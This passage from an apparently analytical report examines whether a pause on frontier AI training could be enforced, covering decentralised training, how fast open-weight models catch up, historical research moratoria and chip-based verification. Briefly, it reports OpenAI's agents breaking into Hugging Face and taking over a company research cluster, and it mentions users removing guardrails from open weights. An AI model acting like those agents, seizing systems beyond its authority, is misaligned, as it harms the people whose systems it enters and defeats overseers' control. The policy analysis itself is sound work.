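Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether such research could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. His model tracks the share of research tasks that AI can do and its efficiency, meaning the amount of research it produces with each unit of compute. Growth accelerates only if both double more than once each time total research effort doubles. From recent trends, he estimates that the share of tasks doubles 3.45 times and efficiency 1.07 times, with a 95% interval of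 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Progress accelerated in 49% of his simulations.

These simulations include only the compute that runs the AI researchers and leave out any shortage of compute for experiments or for training new models. A pause would create such a shortage for large models. Ho thinks this kind of shortage makes runaway progress less likely but not impossible. Tadepalli's result also depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves, which determines how long a fixed limit would last. Progress never accelerated in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it accelerated in 85% of those with the fastest.

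## When training and finished models are spread across many hands

A limit on training runs works only if somebody can find the runs and stop them. People use "distributed" AI to mean three things, and each can threaten such a limit differently. If many laboratories invent new methods, a fixed limit gradually weakens. If one model is trained in many places, the run is harder to find and stop. And once many people have a finished model, a pause on training does not take it away from them.

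### Several sites or many owners

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation controls the training of a model across several distant sites, from decentralised training, in which many owners contribute computers over the internet without a central coordinator. OpenAI used distributed training for GPT-4.5. The start-up Prime Intellect came close to decentralised training with INTELLECT-1, which it trained on chips in different continents. Writers often mix up the terms. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, for example, uses "decentralized" to describe training across data centres that a single company might link together.

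Both kinds usually rely on data parallelism, in which each site trains a full copy of the model on a different share of the data. The sites then exchange corrections to keep their copies identical. Chips inside an ordinary data centre update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over such connections in the traditional way would take 5,000 years.

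Since 2023, however, researchers have found that sites can work alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. They can also compress what they send. The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight lowers quality about as much as losing a third of the compute, and if that trend continued to 10,000 sites, a run would need about six times as much compute for the same result.

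Large companies have turned to distributed training mainly because of electricity. By 2025 the largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts, and several gigawatts are hard to find in one place. Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, but expected developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

Distributed training mainly makes it harder for a regulator to measure the size of a run, because the regulator has to add up the compute at every site, perhaps with the help of several governments. Closing one site might only slow the run down. But one company still decides whether training continues, and a government can order that company to stop.

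Decentralised training could remove that option. In the design that Kryś and colleagues describe, the participating computers coordinate among themselves, check one another's work and carry on if some of them drop out. An authority would have no central operator to summon and no central system to shut down. It would have to find and stop enough of the participants, possibly in dozens of countries, to make the run collapse. No project had achieved full decentralisation when Kryś and colleagues wrote, though some were aiming for it.

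### How large decentralised runs have become

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what the developers say was the largest decentralised pretraining run up to March 2026. They trained the Covenant-72B model, which has 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion fragments of text, using computers whose owners could join or leave without anyone's approval. By the 6 × parameters × fragments rule, this took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the 10²⁵ threshold and a fortieth of the estimate for GPT-4. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used roughly a thousand times as much compute, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

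Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023. Covenant-72B's score was well below GPT-4's reported score, though the test conditions differed.

The run was also less scattered than its open membership suggests. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. Participants exchanged their contributions through a commercial storage service, and a validator scored them and chose which ones to use. A government that wanted to stop such a run could have started with the chips, the storage service or the validator.

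Decentralised runs are growing quickly, however. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold a year at the frontier. If both trends continue:

years to catch up = ln(gap) / ln(20/5)

A thousandfold gap would close in about five years (Epoch AI estimates five and a half). This assumes that the frontier keeps moving. If a halt froze the largest runs, the frontier's growth factor in the formula would fall from 5 to 1, and the same gap would close in 2.3 years. Starting from Covenant-72B, a decentralised run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about one year. Decentralised training would therefore become a problem almost at once for a pause at GPT-4's level, and within a couple of years for one at today's frontier.

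These dates are probably too early, because somebody has to supply the chips for decentralised runs. Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. The equipment behind the cryptocurrency Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these, Epoch AI estimated that decentralised runs might eventually use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as they did at the time of the estimate. The upper end looks optimistic, since Bitcoin attracts equipment by paying its owners, and AI projects would have to offer something comparable. Prime Intellect used a centralised cluster for its later and larger INTELLECT-3 run.

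### Whether AI compute is "just distributed computing"

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, doubts that AI compute is a separate thing to govern. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports Mueller's objection that such compute is "just distributed computing". On this view, AI training depends on the same kinds of chips, networks and software as the rest of the digital economy, so a government that tried to control it would end up trying to control computing in general.

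This argument is largely right about the technology, but it leaves out the scale of frontier training. Very few companies make high-end AI chips, and Barnett points out that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of them, measured by performance. The biggest sites are also becoming easier to spot. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Kryś and colleagues add that the new training methods change where the compute can be but not how much a run needs. Large companies can also adopt any improvement that decentralised projects discover, so they will probably stay ahead.

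Even the largest data centre held less than 2% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a regulator would have to watch more than one or two sites. Idle chips elsewhere could in theory supply a very large decentralised training run. For now, though, a government can pause frontier training without policing every office computer. Mueller's objection is much stronger once training is over, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

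### Why a release cannot be undone

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a developer publishes the weights and later takes down its files, the copies that other people have downloaded remain.

A developer that never releases a model may still be unable to prove to a rival government that it has deleted every copy, because ordinary training saves many copies on many chips. Barnett therefore thinks governments should stop developers from training catastrophically dangerous models at all. A rule that applies only after the finished model is tested may come too late, particularly if the developer publishes the weights before anyone has found the danger.

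People who have the weights can also change them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove the guardrails that make a model refuse dangerous requests. They can also try to make the model more capable. Prime Intellect used more than 800 groups of computers to post-train QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model. In tests that Kryś and colleagues cite, the result seemed to do worse than the original, though it isn't clear whether decentralised training was the cause. But post-training suits scattered computers better than pretraining does, and anyone who starts from published weights avoids the most expensive part of the work.

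Some control remains after a model is published. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a model at scale still requires specialised chips, usually in large data centres, at a cost most people can't afford. This helps against dangers that need many copies at once, such as automated research or an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but much less if a single copy can do serious harm.

### How soon open models would catch up

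Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, in *Beyond DeepSeek*, trace this to late 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Chinese laboratories rushed to build their own models, and open-weight models soon became central to that effort.

A pause that bound only developers of closed models would leave laboratories that release open models free to continue. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar gap in American policy, where the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed models but apparently no open ones.

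Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. It counted back from each day to the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. When the open model had to score strictly higher than the earlier model, the 2026 lag rose to six months.

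The true gap between open and closed models is probably larger than public tests show. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones, and closed companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Cyber capabilities may matter more for safety than general scores. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed by four to seven months. Its earlier tests had shown a gap of six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) still judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber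 lag of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

If closed developers stopped and open developers continued, the time to catch up would be:

months to catch up = lag in months / speed of open developers

Here a speed of 1 means that they keep improving at their usual pace.

| Measure of the lag | Catch-up at usual pace | Catch-up at half pace |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: general capability, no significant difference | 4 months | 8 months |
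| Epoch AI: general capability, strictly higher score | 6 months | 12 months |
| AISI: cyber capabilities | 4–7 months | 8–14 months |
| Epoch AI: cyber capabilities | 6–7 months | 12–14 months |

At their usual pace, open developers would therefore catch up around the end of a six-month halt, or somewhat before. A year-long halt would give them time to pull ahead, even if the true lag were slightly longer than these figures.

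The lag can also shrink suddenly. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on key tests. A model can catch up on general tests while remaining behind in cyber operations, so Amodei's estimate may still have been right.

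As with DeepSeek-V3, a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold might miss these developers even if the halt applied to them. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. The model scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5.

### What followers get from the leaders

Whether open developers could keep up their pace during a halt depends partly on distillation. A developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions, often with the reasoning written out, and trains its own model to produce similar text. In the original, stricter sense, the smaller model learns from the probabilities that the larger one assigns to every possible next fragment of text, but these are rarely available from a competitor's product.

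Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can cut the compute needed to train a model several-fold. The method works less well for smaller models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a difficult science exam. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%.

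Distilling a model also takes little text. About 4 billion fragments are enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models.

Followers copy the leaders' ideas as well as the outputs of leading models. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other laboratories produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. During a halt, followers would have no new models from the leaders to distil and probably fewer ideas to copy. Once they had nearly caught up with the models already on sale, they would depend much more on their own research.

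They are capable of such research, as DeepSeek has shown. But Epoch AI doubts that followers can fully make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. Reasoning models also need a lot of trial and error of their own, which distillation can't replace. Open models would therefore probably approach the leaders quickly and then slow down, so overtaking them would take longer than the measured lag suggests. Nobody knows how much longer, because the leaders have never stopped long enough for anyone to see how followers would progress without them.

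### The case for wide access

Published weights are hard to withdraw, which can also be a reason to publish them. If a few companies or governments control the most capable models, they can raise prices, refuse customers or cut off a whole country. They can't do this to people who have their own copy. Kryś and colleagues describe the hope that cheap, collectively owned models could protect individuals and nations from losing economic and political power. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents decentralised training as a way for networks of smaller actors to build capable models, and says that it directly addresses the concentration of compute.

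Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The AI risk researcher Henry Papadatos called this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. An experiment that Epoch AI published in October supports his point. In it, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates.

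Owning a copy of a model doesn't give people much power if they lack the chips to run it at scale. A company with 100,000 chips can run far more copies than a university with eight. Wide access also depends on companies continuing to publish their models' weights, and they can change their minds. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without publishing the weights. It reportedly planned to offer open versions eventually.

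As a compromise, Barnett suggests that governments limit how many AI chips small buyers can purchase and encourage them to rent computing power remotely instead. This would give many people access while keeping the chips in large data centres that governments can track. It wouldn't satisfy someone who fears concentrated power, because whoever runs the data centre can still turn customers away.

Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralising AI is good overall, but suggest judging it by marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause with other tools. If decentralised models stay well behind the most advanced ones and defences improve in time, governments may not need to intervene.

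A pause would conflict with wide access less than this debate suggests, because the conflict is only over models above the pause's capability limit. Every published model would stay in circulation, and if the limit were the same for all developers, open models could approach it and reduce the leaders' advantage. Once anyone publishes a model above the limit, a government can still stop the next training run, but it can no longer keep that level of capability out of general use.

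## Earlier attempts to halt or restrict research

When the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023, it claimed that society had "hit pause" on dangerous technologies before. Its examples included human cloning, human germline modification and gain-of-function research, which gives viruses and other organisms new abilities. The institute sounded less sure in its newsletter the same month, where it recalled the physicists who petitioned in 1945 against using the atomic bomb on Japan, and it asked whether anyone can really "put the genie back into the bottle".

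Those physicists spoke up only after they had built the bomb. Some of their colleagues had tried to restrain nuclear research six years earlier, when very few laboratories were involved.

### Uranium fission, 1939–40

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction could follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep the details from Nazi Germany. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, only two groups were then running the decisive experiment, one at Columbia University and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie.

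Szilard and his friends cabled a proposal to Paris on 31 March. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Columbia had agreed to hold its papers back, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and two leading British physicists supported the plan. Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", and soon afterwards added that his opinion was "to publish now".

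Weart gives several reasons for the refusal. Joliot-Curie believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He found it hard to believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, he might lose the money he needed to develop nuclear power. He had also seen a press report wrongly suggesting that the Washington group had already announced the key result, when it had observed only a harmless side effect.

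On 22 April *Nature* published the Paris group's estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

A second attempt succeeded in 1940. The United States was still neutral, and its government left censorship to the physicists. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, working through a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the sensitive ones privately and planned to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission. It needed to persuade only a few editors, since nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal, *Physical Review*. The withheld papers appeared in 1946 (APS News,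 2024).

*Physical Review* still published one important result, in its issue of 15 June 1940. This was Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson's discovery of neptunium, the first step towards making plutonium. They had not seen that their work had anything to do with fission. But the physicists did hold back a measurement by Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson showing that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to work in a reactor. German scientists got this wrong in their own experiments and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

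Breit's scheme restricted only publication. American physicists kept working and had a bomb by 1945. Similarly, AI companies that stop publishing their methods may slow their rivals, but their own research continues at the same pace.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that this could turn harmless microbes into dangerous ones. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met seven colleagues at MIT, and their open letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July. According to Time's *Doomsday*, they asked researchers to stop only two kinds of experiment: those with animal tumour viruses, and those that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

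The group had no legal power. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, both describe the moratorium as "universally observed". Berg was hardly a neutral judge, and nobody was inspecting laboratories, but neither account mentions a breach.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers, officials and reporters. They decided that the research should resume under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and similar bodies abroad then issued. The voluntary halt had lasted about seven months.

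Berg thinks the moratorium worked because the scientists doing the research raised the alarm and settled the matter before a permanent opposition had formed. They also wanted to write the rules before somebody else did. Waiting was a small sacrifice, since it postponed a narrow set of experiments for a few months. There was some commercial interest, and Stanford University filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. But the biotechnology industry hardly existed, and Genentech, which grew out of this work, was founded only in 1976. Berg doubts that the same approach would succeed on questions with strong economic interests or deep ethical divisions.

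The danger also turned out to be much smaller than Berg's group feared. Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments since then, with no documented harm to public health. An opponent of an AI pause can therefore call the moratorium a false alarm, and a supporter can reply that it delayed research by seven months and that the field flourished afterwards. Neither knows whether the biologists would have kept waiting if the first evidence had pointed to a real danger and the halt had lasted years.

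### Gain-of-function research, 2012 to today

In late 2011 two teams were preparing to publish experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts that the main authors and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days. They did not end the moratorium until a year later.

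In 2014 American government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1. These accidents changed the government's view of the risk, although none involved an enhanced virus. On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. It could only encourage researchers without federal money to pause such work.

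NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected. In a Q&A that November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that work under contract had stopped, while researchers with grants were asked to pause voluntarily. Agency heads could exempt urgent work. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the H5N1 teams, had to pause studies the government had already approved. He told KCUR (2014) that scientists would "never be able to satisfy critics who call for 'zero risk.'"

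The government planned to finish in less than a year but took 38 months. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when a new system of review by the health department replaced it, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). NIH had funded some gain-of-function experiments during the pause, as its director, Francis Collins, acknowledged in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

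Both flu pauses support the worry that temporary halts get extended. Both also ended, though they affected a small field in which few people had money at stake.

Gain-of-function research was a poor example for the institute to choose in 2023, because the American pause had covered only federal funding and had ended more than five years earlier. The example looks better since July 2026, when the US government issued a policy that NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection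 Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

The US government still has trouble deciding which pathogen experiments are dangerous. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, fears that the new policy could be too loose or too strict. The policy will not cover privately funded research unless Congress passes a law.

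### Edited and cloned babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use the technique to create a baby until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. Many countries already prohibited this by law, but China's rules against it carried no clear criminal penalty.

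In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born in 2019. He had needed only the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which is cheap and widely available, and the help of a fertility clinic. Several American scientists had heard about his plans and some had urged him to stop, but none of them warned the public.

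His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. The norm failed to prevent the first births, but the reaction probably discouraged imitators, and no further births are publicly known. Commercial pressure is growing, however, and by 2025 American start-ups were openly trying to develop embryo editing.

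Human cloning is the institute's best example. After scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, dozens of countries banned the cloning of human babies, and nobody has proved that a cloned baby exists. But few people wanted a cloned child, and most cloned animal embryos died, so there was little to gain by breaking the bans.

The bans on cloned and gene-edited babies mainly forbid using these techniques to start a pregnancy. Laboratory research on embryos has continued in many countries. An equivalent rule for AI would let companies train any model but forbid them to release it, whereas the institute wanted to stop the training itself.

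### Mirror bacteria, since 2024

Many molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Living things use almost only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout, so immune systems might not recognise it and the natural enemies of bacteria might not be able to attack it.

In December 2024, a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned against making mirror organisms in a *Science* article and a 299-page technical report. Several of them had previously hoped to create such organisms themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The group thought creating one was at least a decade away and would need large investments. They did not object to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce, some of which could make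 useful drugs.

The synthetic biologist John Glass says that "pretty much everyone agrees" that mirror life is a very bad idea, but Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. 虎嗅网 reports that no government has banned the research by law, and that scientists disagree about whether a ban is appropriate yet. The American policy of July 2026 works through funding instead. Its definition of dangerous research explicitly includes creating "mirror organisms", according to Clemson University's research compliance office. The think tank RAND wants to go further and prevent anyone, anywhere, from making a mirror organism, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

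No one is known to have defied the consensus against making mirror bacteria, but that consensus will not be properly tested until someone is able to make one.

| | Who asked | Whom it bound | Lever | How long | What ended it | What got out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Szilard and friends | Physicists outside the dictatorships, if they agreed | Personal appeals | A few weeks | Joliot-Curie's refusal | The number of neutrons per fission |
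| Fission, 1940 | Breit's committee | Physicists publishing in American journals | Journals | Until 1946 | The end of the war | The discovery of neptunium |
| Recombinant DNA | Berg and colleagues | All researchers, voluntarily | Professional standing | About 7 months | Guidelines agreed at Asilomar | No known breach |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | US government | Researchers with federal money | Funding | 38 months | A new review system | Exempted, private and foreign work |
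| Heritable genome editing | Scientists and many governments | Everyone in principle, though laws differ | Law and professional standing | Since before 2015 | Still in force | Three known births |
| Mirror bacteria | 38 scientists | Researchers with US federal money; others voluntarily | Professional standing and funding | Since December 2024 | Still in force | Nothing known |

### How frontier AI compares

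**The number of capable groups.** Very few companies can train a frontier model, which looks like an advantage. If each of n groups keeps to an agreement with probability c, and they decide independently, then:

chance that all of them comply = cⁿ

If each group independently had a 90% chance of complying, two groups would both comply 81% of the time, and 50 groups would all comply about 0.5% of the time. Yet the 1939 attempt failed with two decisive groups, while the 1974 moratorium held across a whole field. The calculation leaves out how each group's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Joliot-Curie refused partly because he expected somebody else to publish. Weart suggests he might have found the plan more believable if Fermi or another leading physicist had written to him.

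The damage a single breach does also matters. Joliot-Curie's paper gave the neutron count to physicists everywhere, but He Jiankui's experiment did not make edited babies common. A company that secretly trains a model beyond the limit is closer to He, at least until it publishes the weights and, like Joliot-Curie, makes its result available to everyone.

New methods come from a much larger group of researchers. McMillan and Abelson's paper is a warning that screening can miss important work. "Attention Is All You Need," which introduced the Transformer, tested it mainly on translation, and a committee screening AI papers in 2017 could easily have let it through. AI researchers also post much of their work online without waiting for a journal, so no editor today could do what *Physical Review* did in 1940.

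Frontier AI is easier to restrict than most of biology in one respect, because its equipment is more visible. He Jiankui could work unnoticed because his equipment looked like that of any other laboratory, whereas a frontier training run needs a huge data centre. Inspectors might still be unable to establish what the data centre's chips are doing, and small experiments on new methods don't need such conspicuous equipment.

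The comparison with Asilomar is weakest on commercial reward. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to. It notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are both seeking market dominance before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Even in 1939, the prospect of losing research money helped to defeat an agreement.

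The physicists found ways to make it easier for scientists to withhold their results. Breit protected each author's claim to a discovery by recording its date, and Szilard suggested paying young scientists who gave up publishing. Recording a date would not protect a company's market share, and compensating a company for a lost year would cost far more than supplementing a physicist's salary. Companies also fund their own research, so a government can't stop them by withholding grants as it did in 2014. It would need a law or regulation, as Epstein says it would for private research on pathogens.

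**Military value.** The German advance through France helped persuade American physicists to accept censorship, but it also gave their government a reason to build the bomb. Rivalry between the United States and China could likewise make AI laboratories more secretive without making them stop. President Trump has already rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Biologists in 1974 faced less of this pressure, since most major governments had signed a treaty against biological weapons two years earlier.

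Experts on mirror life mostly agree about the danger, while virologists are split over gain-of-function research. AI researchers were just as divided in 2023. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have since endorsed slowing down in principle, but they have not agreed on which work should stop. Berg's group could name the experiments it was worried about, and mirror-life scientists can set the limit at a mirror cell that reproduces. The 2023 pause letter's threshold for AI systems, "more powerful than GPT-4", was less clear.

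The campaign against mirror bacteria resembles the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence more than the six-month pause, because both the campaign and the call ask researchers to give up something that nobody has yet made. But the biologists had no investors waiting for a mirror bacterium, and the difference between a molecule and a living cell gives them a clear place to stop. An AI company that approaches superintelligence through a series of slightly better models may have no such clear place.

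## How a halt could be checked: chips, training runs and research

Biologists kept the 1974 moratorium without anyone inspecting their laboratories. The United States and China would be unlikely to stop training frontier models without inspections, because each would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. They would need verification, meaning any method that gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping an agreement. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that governments might want to check, including the compute used for training, the results of safety tests and how people use a finished model. To check a halt, inspectors mainly need to know where the chips are, what they are computing, and whether anyone is developing methods that need fewer of them. Large data centres are hard to hide, so chips are easier to find than a new method, which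 may be only a page of code.

### Where the chips are

Governments can keep track of AI chips because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on the best chips. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* puts their price at $200 million each and says they have remote kill switches, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, concludes that governments could monitor production and, in the worst case, halt it. It considers a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today, because the plant would be too large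 and complex.

A halt in AI chip production need not stop the supply of phones. AI chips differ enough from phone chips that inspectors could tell which kind a factory was making, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* from If Anyone Builds It. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) points out that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build, so a country outside the agreement could not quickly replace the lost supply.

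The United States already uses this leverage against China. According to AI Central, the Biden administration tightened its 2022 export controls every year and negotiated parallel ones with Japan and the Netherlands. In January 2025 it added a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration rescinded four months later. In March 2026 members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would put tracking technology in exported chips. But export controls only restrict who may buy chips. To check a halt, governments would also have to track chips after they are sold, including those in their own countries.

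Under a chip registry, manufacturers would record each chip and its buyer, owners would report every transfer, and inspectors would compare the register with the racks in each data centre. This is fairly simple for new chips, but chips already in use are harder to find. The statistician William Fithian argues in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that businesses leave long paper trails, because a company that hid $10 million of computers from the tax authorities would lose a large deduction. His argument is persuasive about businesses, but it doesn't help much against a government that hides its own data centre.

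Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would therefore combine sales records with intelligence work, monitoring of electricity use and short-notice inspections. They reject registering only new chips, even though these will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the number of missing chips, not their share of the total. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s and a registry covered 99% of them, 200,000 would still be missing.

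*Is a pause enforceable?* estimates that a pause can be enforced as long as a prohibited run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though deliberate concealment could raise that figure. If each H100 sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, 10,000 of them perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. A determined government might therefore be able to secretly break a pause set at GPT-4's level. Inspectors could miss more chips without losing the ability to enforce a pause set at the 2026 frontier.

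### What the hardware can prove

A registry records where a chip is but not what it is doing. Data centre owners could provide logs of how they used their chips, but they can falsify those logs, so engineers have proposed building the checks into the chips.

Some of the technology needed to check a halt already exists. American export rules limit the processing performance of chips sold to certain countries, and some current chips can run software in a protected area and produce cryptographic evidence of what ran there. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that a fixed performance limit doesn't help when owners want to keep running frontier models, because it would slow permitted work too. A halt therefore calls for chips that run at full speed except when someone tries to train on them.

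Proposals for controlling chips include firmware that works only while the owner holds a valid licence, and taps on the network between chips, which could help because chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data. Mechanisms that would enforce a rule, rather than only report a breach, remain largely policy proposals. Most are also designed to stop a person who shouldn't have the chip, but the adversary could be the model running on it. Designers have had good reason to plan for that since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's research clusters.

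Scher and colleagues point out that remote checks also fail if an owner refuses to update the chip's firmware, so inspectors must still know where the chip is. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the centres to reopen. He says he is not an expert and that AI agents did much of his research, but Fithian, who is more optimistic about a pause, agrees that the tools are still in development.

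### A draft agreement to limit training

Scher and colleagues, who include Barnett, wrote their draft in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict training for as long as necessary, possibly decades. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections. The draft sorts new training runs by size:

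| Training compute | Rule | Earlier work of this size |
|---|---|---|
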